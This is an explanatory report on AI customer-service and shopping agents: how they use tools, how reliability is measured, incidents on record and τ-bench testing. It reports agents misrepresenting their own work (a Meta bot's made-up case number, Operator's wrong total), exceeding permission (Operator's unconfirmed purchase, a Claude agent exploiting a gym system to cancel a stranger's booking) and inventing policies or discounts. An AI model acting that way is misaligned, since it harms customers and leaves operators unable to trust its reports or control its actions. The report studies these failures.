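# How reliable AI customer-service agents are, and what their failures do to public trust

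## What happens when an AI agent handles an order or an account

An AI customer-service agent is a language model that talks with a company's customers and can also act on the company's systems. A language model is a program that has learned to carry on a conversation from very large amounts of text. By itself it only produces text, but once a company connects it to its business software, that text can trigger an order lookup, a refund or a change of address. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, warns in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that such systems could undermine trust in AI and in consumer markets if businesses run them without proper safeguards, but it did not test this prediction.

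Older kinds of automated service are still used alongside agents. A menu-driven bot offers buttons ("Track a parcel", "Return an item") and follows a fixed script for each one, so it can't help a customer whose problem has no button. A question-answering chatbot lets customers type in their own words and gives them information, such as the rules on returns, but leaves them to arrange the return. An agent chooses the next step and carries it out. In practice, the categories overlap. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, recommends designs in which generative AI works out what the customer wants and conventional automation completes the transaction in the background. This hybrid is still an agent, because the model's interpretation of the request determines which transaction runs.

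It is hard to tell how many companies use agents for this work. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026*. Nine per cent said their organisations were scaling AI agents in service operations, the category closest to customer service. The figure excludes pilots and experiments, and it is a share of respondents, who may not be representative of companies in general. For comparison, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 per cent of US firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026.

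### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer with two open orders writes to an online shop, "Where is my order, and can you send it to my new address?" The shop and its rules are invented, but the sequence of steps is typical. The language model handles some of the steps, and ordinary software handles the rest. That software applies rules that programmers wrote and always gives the same answer for the same input.

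Before customers arrive, the shop's engineers write instructions for the model, including the company's rules, and a list of tools. A tool is an operation on a company system that the model may request. This shop's tools list a customer's orders, open a single order, change the delivery address on an order, change the address on an account, and pass the conversation to an employee. To use a tool, the model writes a request. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the conversation, which the model reads before it writes again, so the model never accesses the database directly. Researchers build simulated shops and airlines from the same parts. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes each test environment as a set of tools, a database and a policy.

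The shop first has to establish who is writing. If the customer has logged in, the website has already done this. If not, the model asks for an email address or order number and picks it out of the reply, and ordinary software compares it with the record. Software is a better choice than the model for this comparison because it can match two strings exactly and no customer can argue it into a different result. The access granted by a successful check varies. One vendor's help page, Shipped Suite's *How does AI verifies customer identity*, describes two levels. A match on the account's email address or phone number opens the order history, account details and subscriptions, while a check on a single order opens only that order. Under the narrower check, the agent in this example would have access to one order and no sign that "my order" might mean another.

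Say the customer has logged in. The model can now reply, ask a question or request something from a company system, and the sensible choice is to list the orders. It therefore writes a tool call, a structured request from the model to a company system, which might look like this: `list_orders(customer: 2291)`. The surrounding software checks that the tool exists, that the request has the right form and, in a careful design, that customer 2291 is the person logged in. None of those checks tests whether listing the orders was the right move. Listing orders is a read action, meaning that it fetches a record and changes nothing. The result comes back as text:

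| Order | Contents | Status | Delivery address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4417 | Running shoes | With the courier, due Monday | Old address |
| 4432 | Desk lamp | Not yet packed | Old address |

The customer's wording doesn't make clear which order they mean. "Where is my order" fits the shoes, which are in transit, while "Can you send it to my new address" fits the lamp, which has not left the warehouse. The model can safely report where both orders are, but it needs a specific order number to change an address, so it has to either ask which order the customer means or pick one.

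Ordinary software cannot detect when the model picks the wrong order. Orders 4417 and 4432 both exist and belong to this customer, so a call naming either one passes every check on form and ownership. The same problem can occur with the address, which the customer has not typed and the account may not hold. If the model makes up a plausible one, the request will still be valid, but the parcel will be sent to the wrong street.

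Suppose the model asks, and the customer answers "both, please" and types the new address. The agent then applies the company's policy, which sets out what the agent may do, for whom and under what conditions. This shop allows an address change until the warehouse packs the order, so the lamp qualifies but the shoes, which are already packed, do not. The shop also requires the agent to read the new address back and get a yes.

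A company can put such a rule in the model's instructions, but then the model has to apply it correctly in every conversation. Alternatively, programmers can build the rule into the tool, so that a request to redirect a packed order returns an error whatever the model has written. "No changes after packing" is easy to code, but "Make an exception for a customer in real difficulty" is hard to code, so the company has to leave that judgement to the model or an employee.

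The agent may need to hand the conversation about the shoes to a human employee, who could ring the courier. This handoff is usually one more tool call. The model can choose to make it, or ordinary software can force it, for instance whenever a refund exceeds a set sum. Handoffs are common in the agents businesses use today, according to the CMA, and businesses still give those agents limited authority in dealings with consumers.

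To change the lamp's delivery address, the model reads the new address back, the customer confirms it, and the model writes another tool call, `change_order_address(order: 4432, address: …)`. This is a write action, meaning it changes a record, so the choice of tool matters more than it did with the lookup. If the model had called the similar tool that changes the account's address, next month's orders would go to the new home, but the lamp would still go to the old one.

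*SABER* (2025), which included simulated airline and retail service, found that mistakes in looking up information had little or no effect on whether agents completed their tasks, while mistakes in actions that change records had a large effect. This result covers only task completion. An agent can still cause harm without changing a record, for example by giving a customer's home address to the wrong person.

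The order system then returns a confirmation or an error, and the model writes a closing message telling the customer that the lamp will go to the new address, the shoes are due at the old one on Monday, and a colleague will ask the courier about them. Nothing in the basic mechanism ensures that this message matches the result. A model can write "all done" after an error, or without having made a tool call. This failure is called false success.

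The trajectory is the full record of the conversation, including every message, tool call and tool result. The final state is what the company's database contains when the conversation ends. If an agent guesses that the customer means the lamp order, without asking, and happens to be right, the lamp's record looks the same as it would after careful work. Only the trajectory shows that the agent guessed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the entire trajectory, on the grounds that an agent's reliability depends on how it acts throughout the task.

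### Agents that act for the shopper

Other agents work for the buyer. For example, a person asks for a desk lamp under £40, and the agent searches websites, compares offers and goes through the checkout. The agent follows the shopper's instructions instead of the company's policy and often acts by clicking and typing in a web browser, so the shop controls neither its instructions nor its tools.

The CMA describes early shopping agents as able to search, compare and start simple actions once the user confirms. But OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as an example of the gap between test results and performance in use.

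Customers are already taking service problems to general AI tools. Customers Gartner surveyed in February and March 2026 were about three times as likely to have used a third-party tool such as ChatGPT as a company's own chatbot in their most recent service interaction. Of those who use generative AI, 58% had used it to complete a task for them. Gartner analyst Eric Keller says customers still come to the company when they need a transaction or information from their own account.

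If a shopper's agent sent the message about the two orders, the shop would have to establish who the customer is and whether the agent may act for them. The CMA expects reliable ways of verifying both to become essential. On 30 October 2026, the CMA and the UK's financial, data-protection and communications regulators published a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents.

### Accuracy and reliability

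Accuracy is how often an agent succeeds, while reliability covers whether it succeeds every time it is given the same task, whether it fails in predictable ways, and whether its failures do limited harm.

Two agents with the same accuracy can deserve very different amounts of trust. Suppose each attempts 100 address changes and completes 80. One fails on every foreign address but no others, so the shop can send foreign addresses to an employee and leave the rest to the agent. The other fails about one time in five on any kind of order, so the shop would have to check every change to catch the errors. The average success rate doesn't show this difference, which is the main reason Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from accuracy.

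They borrow their scheme from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than average performance. It has four parts:

- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when the same task comes round again. If the message about two orders gets a clarifying question on Monday and a guess on Tuesday, consistency is poor even when the guess is right.
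- Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions shift. The order system may time out, dates may arrive in another format, or a customer may write "end my plan" where another wrote "cancel my subscription".
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. A company that wants uncertain cases to go to an employee needs confidence scores that are lower when the agent is wrong.
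- Safety has a narrow meaning here: how often the agent breaks the limits on its conduct, and how much harm follows when it does.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well in 99 conversations and does something catastrophic in the hundredth would still score well. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* also describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic, and it adds recoverability as a criterion for systems that act on the outside world. This makes sense for a shop, where correcting the address on a lamp that hasn't been packed takes an employee seconds, but money refunded to a stranger may never come back.

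A more capable agent is not automatically more reliable. A menu-driven bot handles very few requests, but it handles them the same way every time. A language model can handle requests that no programmer foresaw, but the same flexibility means it can respond to one request differently on different days.

In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan disagree that reliability stops mattering once accuracy is high enough, though they take the argument seriously. They think agents working on their own where the stakes are high would need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track for that.

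The threshold is their judgement, not a measurement, and it suits some service work better than others. A shop with 10,000 conversations a day would have 100 failures a day at 99% accuracy and 10 at 99.9%. It might well accept 100 failures on questions about where a parcel is. For refunds, it would first want to know how many of those failures it could reverse, which an accuracy figure doesn't show.

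## Failures on record in deployed systems

Companies rarely publish what their customer-service systems get wrong. The public record consists mostly of screenshots that customers posted online or gave to journalists, along with company apologies, a tribunal ruling and a data-breach filing. Some of the systems could only answer questions, while others could change accounts or spend money. In most cases outsiders know what the customer saw but not which part of the system failed.

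### Wrong statements

The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal's small-claims ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) gives the fullest account of any of these failures. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. When Moffatt asked the website's chatbot about these fares, it replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual rule, which excluded claims made after travel.

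Moffatt bought two tickets at the ordinary price, applied for the refund within a week and then exchanged emails with the airline for most of the winter. In February 2023, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still didn't pay the refund, and Moffatt took the case to the tribunal.

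To win a claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that they lost money as a result. The tribunal found for Moffatt on all five points.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was one part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline had to answer for what customers read there, in a chat window as much as on an ordinary page.

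The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was available through the link. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of the website against another. Finally, Air Canada relied on its contract terms, but that defence failed because it did not supply the relevant ones. The tribunal ordered it to pay C$812.02, which covered C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

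The ruling has limits as a precedent. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, as the law firm Lerners notes, and Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court. A company could also still use the contract defence if it produced the contract documents. Still, the central reasoning is ordinary consumer law and would apply to almost any business that puts a chatbot on its website.

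The case is much weaker evidence about language models than about liability. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The point about liability still stands because Rivers held the company responsible regardless of what produced the text.

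Whether a company is bound by an offer its chatbot makes is a harder legal question. The tribunal in *Moffatt* compensated a customer for relying on wrong information, but did not decide this question. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026, in which a business asked for legal advice in the UK after its chat assistant created an 80 per cent discount and a customer used it to order more than £8,000 of goods. Nobody has independently confirmed the story. The essay argues that courts should apply the existing rules on how businesses act through their agents, in particular apparent authority, under which a company can be bound by promises that its representative reasonably appeared entitled to make.

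The AI system that answered support email for Cursor, an AI coding program, invented a policy to explain a software fault. In April 2025, some customers found that the program logged them out when they switched between computers. When they wrote to support, the AI system replied as "Sam" and described one device per subscription as "a core security feature", eWeek reports.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, apologised publicly and said customers were free to use several machines. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, quoting The Register, reports that he also said the company had refunded the developer who raised the issue and now labelled AI-written support emails. A race condition on slow connections appears to have caused the logouts. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two operations finishes first,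 and the company fixed the fault.

An ordinary bug logged people out, and then, in a separate failure, the support system presented the bug as a deliberate rule. A customer who believed the reply had no reason to report a fault, so this kind of mistake also hurts the company. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes a wave of cancellations but gives no count. eWeek mentions only threats to cancel.

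In July 2026, Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription, emailed customers to say that prices would rise by a few dollars. Because of a typing error, it told one customer that a delivery of 48 rolls for $66 would become 24 rolls for $69.50. When the customer wrote back to question this, the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong figures and apologised for "unclear messaging".

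The correct new price was $69.50 for the same 48 rolls, a rise of about 5 per cent. The mistaken version would have more than doubled the price per roll, from $1.38 to $2.90, according to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*. The company told SmartCompany, the news site that broke the story, that it had shut the agent down immediately, sent the customer a correction and fixed the root cause. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, adds that the company was still deciding what part AI should play in its customer support.

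Neither article identifies the root cause, which determines the right remedy. CXM blames a tendency to agree with people instead of admitting doubt, and recommends that an agent check the source system again whenever a customer disputes a price. That would have helped if the agent had simply repeated the figures in the email. But if the subscription record contained the same typing error, a second lookup would have returned the same wrong number, and the company would have needed to correct its data or send the query to an employee.

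A customer's attempt to check a fact can also end in a scam. Willison (2024) describes a man who found a suspicious phone number while searching for Facebook customer support. He pasted it into Meta AI, the general chatbot in Facebook Messenger, and asked whether it was a Facebook help line. The chatbot told him the number was legitimate, but it belonged to a scammer. As with the toilet-paper subscription, the customer asked because he was suspicious, and the company's own system reassured him.

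### A support case that did not exist

In April 2026 Daniel Fisk Bennett, a counsellor and video creator in Washington State, caught a support chatbot in a false claim about its own actions. He needed to change his Facebook page's name to his legal name to be paid for his videos. He told the television station KIRO 7 that the chatbot took him in circles for days. After dozens of messages he was still asking for a phone call or an email from a person.

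He asked whether it was really escalating his case or just telling him so. It said it was, gave him a case number and told him to expect a response from a human agent. He then asked whether it had misled him by claiming to have created a ticket. "Yeah, kinda," it replied, and said it had made up the case number and had not created one. It offered to try creating a real ticket.

This looks like false success, but the chatbot's retraction is poor evidence because the same system gave the original assurance, and Fisk Bennett's question invited the retraction. Only Meta holds the trajectory, which would show whether the model ever made a tool call to open a case. Meta did not answer KIRO 7's three requests for comment over ten days. The name change went through about a month after the trouble began, while the station was interviewing Fisk Bennett. That delay is consistent with a ticket that never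 existed, but also with a real one in a slow queue.

Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told KIRO 7 that the behaviour did not surprise her. She said developers build chatbots to satisfy users, so a made-up ticket number counts as a valid solution if it satisfies the user. Mitchell's explanation is that Facebook's agent had no way to pass the conversation to a person. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different repairs. Meta could add a handoff tool if none existed, but if the model had one and did not use it, Meta would need to check the model's claims against company records. Neither Jaques nor Mitchell had access to those records. Fisk Bennett has filed a complaint with the Washington State attorney general.

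### Account access for the wrong people

The largest case on record began in the same month and also involved Meta. In March, Meta (2026) had announced a support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could act on some requests, including password resets, and had begun offering it to some people in the US and Canada who could not log in. A password reset is an especially risky write action because whoever receives the reset link can take over the account.

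On 31 May Meta discovered that attackers were using High Touch Support, an AI-assisted recovery tool, to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) puts the number of people affected at 20,225 and dates the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks earlier. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers reportedly took over several prominent accounts, including those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

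Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in its *Incident Notification* (2026) that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". The company blamed separate code, which it said did not properly check that the email address given by the person requesting a reset matched the one on the account. TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026) quotes the same wording from Meta's letter to Maine.

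The total is an upper limit because, according to Meta, some of the logins may have come from the accounts' real owners. Meta counted accounts that had no two-factor authentication (a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone), had their passwords reset through the tool, and had probably been entered by an outsider. Intruders could have read private messages, contact details and dates of birth, but Meta does not know what information, if any, they viewed.

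Meta switched the tool off the day it found the problem and cancelled the reset links that the faulty code had produced. It locked the affected accounts behind a security check and told their owners to choose new passwords. It promised to fix the email check before bringing the tool back, and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. Meta notified users on 19 June, according to the Maine listing.

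Meta's account differs from news reports, which described attackers tricking an AI. According to Meta, ordinary software was responsible for the check that should have stopped the request, and that software was broken, so the attackers didn't have to persuade the language model to break a rule. Meta has an interest in clearing its AI product of blame, but it gave this explanation to state law-enforcement officials, and the explanation is specific enough that an investigator with access to the code could test it.

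Even if Meta is right, "functioned as intended" describes only one component. The service as a whole, including the model, the tools and the checks, gave a stranger the means to log in to another person's account, and that person lost it. A better language model would not have fixed the check that compares two email addresses, because that check is ordinary code. Anyone evaluating a customer-service agent therefore has to test the whole system.

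### Purchases and cancellations without permission

OpenAI's Operator, an agent that worked for the shopper rather than a shop, made a purchase without its user's approval. Geoffrey Fowler describes the incident in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and logged it in to grocery services that had his card details. On one site it found eggs for $5.99, but with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to see the final price.

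Operator switched to Instacart and bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 while Fowler was away from his computer. Delivery, a tip and other charges brought the total to $31.43. He learned of the purchase from his credit card app. Operator later reported the order but gave the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen hid some of the fees.

OpenAI had anticipated this kind of mistake, and the *Operator System Card*, the product's safety document, lists confirmation prompts before critical actions as a protection. The company told Fowler that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which implies that his case was not the only one. It also promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of unclear situations where the model should ask the user. That wording suggests that the model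 itself determined, at least in part, when to ask for permission.

Soon afterwards, in May, OpenAI (2025) announced that it was replacing the model behind Operator with a newer one while keeping the same layers of protection. AARP, the US organisation for older people, reports that the agent mode OpenAI later built into ChatGPT also asks for permission before a purchase, and that OpenAI acknowledges remaining risks.

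A shopper's agent can also harm other customers. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an August entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, describes an agent running on Anthropic's Claude that used a security flaw in a gym's booking system to cancel a stranger's reservation and move its owner up the waiting list. The entry describes the agent as acting autonomously but also refers to misuse, so it is unclear how much the owner had asked for. The gym could have prevented this by checking that every cancellation came from the account that held the reservation, without knowing whether a person or an agent had sent the request.

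Anthropic also put an AI system, Claudius, in charge of a shop as an experiment. OECD's *AI Chatbot Mismanages Store, Causes Financial Loss and Chaos* (2025) records that Claudius gave away goods without authority, invented promotions, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and lost more than $200 in a month. Because this was an AI developer's trial, it is weak evidence of how often a commercial service would make the same mistakes.

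### Odd behaviour

The most widely shared failures are often the least harmful. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the UK delivery firm DPD, could not get its chatbot to help with a missing parcel. He asked it for a poem criticising the company, and it wrote one, reprinted in Fortune (2024), about a useless chatbot named DPD. The chatbot also swore when he asked it to. His post about the exchange went viral, and DPD disabled the chatbot.

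The poem cost no customer money, but the chatbot failed Beauchamp in a practical way because it could neither find his parcel nor connect him to someone who could. Many other conversations must end that way without anyone posting them. Mitchell mentions a case similar to the poem, in which a user got the restaurant chain Chipotle's agent to answer coding questions in March 2026. That wasted some of the company's computing budget but apparently upset no customers.

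Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, drew attention in early 2026 by talking about its "mother". Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, examines the case in *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (University of Sydney, 2026). Olive runs on a language model, but comments by a Woolworths spokesperson suggest the remarks came from scripts people had written several years earlier. When a customer typed something that looked like a date of birth, an old decision tree probably responded with a matching "fun fact". Woolworths removed the script after customers complained.

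Mitchell instead says that Olive raised the subject unprompted after an attempt to make it more personable. Gal's version is better supported because it rests on what the company told the Australian Financial Review and explains what triggered the remarks. If it is right, one of the best-known examples of strange AI behaviour in 2026 was ordinary scripted software working as programmed.

Olive also got the prices of basic items wrong, which matters more to someone on a tight budget. When Gal asked for the price of a product, Olive gave its stock status and explained the pickup fees instead. A language model has no access to today's prices unless the company connects it to a live database, and Gal suggests that a weak connection could explain the errors. Woolworths has not confirmed this.

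### Switching the system off or bringing people back

DPD, Who Gives A Crap and Meta all took their systems offline. This is the quickest way for a company to stop further harm, and it makes sense while nobody knows the cause. Anysphere kept using AI for support email and labelled the replies as AI-generated. Woolworths deleted the script behind Olive's remarks about a mother and left Olive running. That was a reasonable response to the remarks, but it did not address the prices.

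Some companies have brought human staff back to customer service. Amiram Shachar, who runs the security company Upwind, told Goldman that the payments company Klarna reversed its plan to replace all its human agents in February 2025, after complaints about false statements by its chatbot. Shachar was speaking as an outsider, so his remark does not establish Klarna's reasons. Rehiring is weak evidence of any particular fault in an AI system, because a company might also rehire if it has more calls than it expected or if customers with complicated problems want to talk to a person.

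### What a list of incidents can show

A single well-documented case can prove that a type of failure happens outside the laboratory. In Fowler's egg case, an agent skipped a confirmation its developer requires, and in the Instagram breach, a recovery system went into service with a broken identity check. A company choosing an agent can turn each case into a test. It could dispute a correct price and then an incorrect one, ask for a human and check whether a ticket was created, or request a password reset with an address that isn't on the account.

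The list can't be used to calculate failure rates, compare companies' agents, or tell whether agents are getting worse. One shop's agent might fail ten times as often as another's, but if one customer of each sent a screenshot to a newspaper, both shops would appear in the list once. Mitchell writes that more and more companies are paying for such mistakes. That may be true, but more agents in service and more journalists looking for these stories would give the same impression.

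Errors are also more likely to become public when the customer notices them and has an audience. Fowler is a newspaper columnist, Fisk Bennett has more than 100,000 YouTube subscribers, and Cursor's customers are programmers who discuss their tools on busy public forums. A subscriber who believes a wrong price and cancels may never learn of the error. The record leaves out a great many successful conversations and an unknown number of unreported failures, so it cannot show whether the true failure rate is higher or lower than the headlines suggest.

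Repetition adds to the confusion because Gal, Goldman, Mitchell and CXM all retell the Air Canada case, so someone who reads all four articles reads about the same 2022 chatbot answer four times. Incident databases depend on the same coverage. The AI Incident Database's entry on the egg purchase, *Incident 1028*, is based only on Fowler's article. The OECD monitor labels its summaries as AI-generated.

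The Instagram breach has an official count, 20,225 accounts, because companies have to report certain data breaches to state authorities. The tool's failure rate cannbe calculated from that figure alone, and neither Meta nor Maine has said how many resets the tool handled correctly. These filings do not cover wrong prices or invented ticket numbers, so there is no comparable count for the other kinds of failure.

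Companies publish some favourable figures, but these are hard to use. Meta said in March 2026 that a majority of people who gave feedback on its support assistant reported a positive experience. It did not say how many people that was, or what share of users gave feedback. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reported that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30 per cent in a year, and that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30 per cent in relative terms. Meta gave no starting rate, so a 30 per cent rise could mean going from 10 to 13 recoveries in every 100 attempts, or from 60 to 78.

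In a Qualtrics survey of 20,000 people, quoted by KIRO 7, nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI use in general. Unlike a list of incidents, the survey includes people whose conversations never made the news. But customers' opinions are only a rough check on reliability, since a customer may be annoyed by a correct refusal or pleased by the promise of a refund that never arrives.

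OpenAI has measured Operator's error rate, but in tests rather than daily use. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports from the system card that the agent made errors on 13 per cent of standard tasks before confirmations. Five per cent of tasks had serious errors, such as an email sent to the wrong person. Confirmations cut both rates by 90 per cent, which would leave a serious error in about one task in 200. No confirmation appeared in Fowler's case, so the rate without confirmations is the relevant one.

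## Testing whether the agent completes the task

Researchers measure how often an agent fails by giving it a fixed set of tasks in a simulated business and counting how many it completes. They know the correct outcome of every task in advance, and no real customer loses money when the agent fails a task.

A widely used test of this kind is τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"). It comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents for other businesses and so has a commercial interest in how people measure them. However, the tasks and code are public, and other groups also run the test. Sierra's published scores are for general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and xAI, so a buyer can't use them to judge how well Sierra's own agents work.

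### How the test works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built two simulated businesses, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The shop's records cover 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Every task has four parts:

- A database, with tools for reading and changing it.
- A policy document in the agent's instructions. The tools enforce some of its rules, but the agent has to apply others itself, such as how many free bags a passenger gets.
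- A simulated customer, which is a second language model playing a person with a particular goal. Its instructions are hidden from the agent, and it can't see the agent's tool calls.
- An answer key, which lists the write actions a correct agent would make and any facts it has to give the customer.

The simulated customer opens with a request. The agent can then take up to 30 actions, each either a message or a tool call. The simulated customer ends the conversation when it has finished. Ordinary software then compares the final state of the database with the correct one and searches the agent's messages for the required facts. The agent passes if both checks succeed and otherwise gets no credit.

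This grading is fast and needs no human judgement, but it works only if each task has exactly one correct final state. If the simulated customer's instructions don't specify which card should receive a refund, for example, the agent could do everything right and still be marked as failing. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote each set of instructions, ran an agent on the task, read the record of what it did, removed any ambiguity and tried again. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and checked the ones the agent rarely or never completed.

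### One task and its grade

In one shop task, the simulated customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She has to mention both requests together. If the shop can do only one, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is in debt, sad and "very brief".

The task is difficult because the policy allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order. A careful agent looks up the order and the prices of the cheaper versions, then tells Davis that she can get $54.04 back for the bottle or save $41.64 through the exchanges. She chooses the return. The agent asks her to confirm it, then calls the tool `return_delivered_order_items` with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card.

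To pass, the agent must make that return, change nothing else in the database, and include both "54.04" and "41.64" in its messages. It fails if it exchanges the chair first, or if it returns the bottle without mentioning the $41.64.

But an agent would still pass if it made the return without asking Davis for the confirmation that the policy requires. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that passing is necessary but may not be sufficient for success. Tasks in which the agent should refuse a request have a similar weakness. The correct final state is the same as the starting state, so an agent that did nothing would match it.

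An agent can also pass without using the policy. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document, OpenAI's GPT-4o fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks, but from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, which have more complicated rules. For that model, the shop tasks mostly tested common sense and tool use, while the airline tasks were a much better test of following rules.

### Customers with tools, banking documents and phone calls

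In the first version of the test, only the agent could change anything. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers have tools too. A customer whose mobile data has stopped working can check the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode, but the agent has to work out what is wrong and explain what to do. The grade depends on whether the problem is fixed at the end, for example whether the phone is connected. Agents completed about 20 percentage points fewer tasks when they had to guide a customer than when they had all the tools themselves, so explaining the repair was a large part of the difficulty.

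The early versions also gave the agent the whole policy at the start. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank with 698 documents that the agent has to search. The average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. The agent starts with 14 tools and can learn about another 51 only by reading the documents, so it can't use one of those if it misses the page that describes it. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the bank's rules and the card's transaction history require the agent to cancel it instead.

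*τ-Voice*, also from 2026, turns 278 of the shop, airline and phone-company tasks into phone calls. A language model writes the caller's words, and speech software reads them aloud in a range of accents. The simulation adds background noise, phone-line compression and brief gaps in the sound, and it lets the caller and the agent talk over each other. Agents often fail at identity checks. If the agent mishears one letter of a name, it can't find the account or complete the rest of the task.

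### Single-try scores

The basic score, pass^1, is the share of tasks an agent completes on a single try, averaged over tries. A stricter score, pass^k, is the chance that the agent completes the same task in all k tries. Newer scores come from Sierra's *τ-knowledge* for banking and *τ-voice* for phone calls, and from the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis.

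| Tasks | Date | Best system | Single-try score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | June 2024 | GPT-4o | 61.2% | Yao and colleagues |
| Airline | June 2024 | GPT-4o | 35.2% | Yao and colleagues |
| Phone company | June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | Barres and colleagues |
| Shop, airline and phone company | 2026 | Several leading models | Above 80% | Sierra |
| Phone calls | August 2025 | gpt-realtime-1.0 | 30% | Sierra |
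| Phone calls | April 2026 | grok-voice-think-fast-1.0 | 67% | Sierra |
| Banking | March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | Shi and colleagues |
| Banking | Later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | Sierra |
| Banking | December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | Artificial Analysis |

Searching is only part of what makes the banking tasks hard. When Shi and colleagues gave agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score was still only 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5. The agents still drew the wrong conclusions from the documents or took the wrong actions.

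The three banking scores should not be read as one trend. The March figure is the best result from several search methods. For the 37.4% result, Sierra gave every model the same choice of keyword search, search by meaning and a command line. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests, and its leaderboard doesn't establish that the models had the same search tools. Models have very probably improved at these tasks since March, but it is unclear how much of the rise from 25.5% to 51.3% comes from better models rather than a different set-up.

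The top scores on the December leaderboard are also very close. Grok 4.6 scored 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 50.5%. The set has 97 tasks, so the gap between first and third place is less than one task, which is too small to be a reason to choose one model over another.

The voice scores are easier to compare with text scores because both tests use the same tasks and grading. Sierra puts the best text models at about 85%, so voice agents had closed much of the gap with text by April. But the voice test covers only English, and its accents come from speech software instead of recorded speakers. Sierra describes the absolute numbers as indicative. A company with callers in several languages would need its own test.

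### Errors in the answer keys

Until recently, errors in the test caused many of the failures on the airline tasks. *SABER*, which includes an audit by researchers at Amazon, lists corrections to 24 of the 50 airline tasks and 18 of the 115 shop tasks. To pass one airline task, an agent had to break the airline's policy by sending a passenger a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only if the passenger changes or cancels the booking, which this passenger didn't want to do.

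Another faulty answer key involved Mei Davis's order. In a related task, the agent had to exchange an item for the cheapest version, but the key listed the same item number for both the old item and the new one.

Not every correction affected the score, since some only removed an unnecessary search or let the agent do two things in a different order, which would usually leave the database in the same final state. By the audit's estimate, the errors limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. That implies roughly 15 airline tasks and nine shop tasks had errors that could cause a correct agent to fail.

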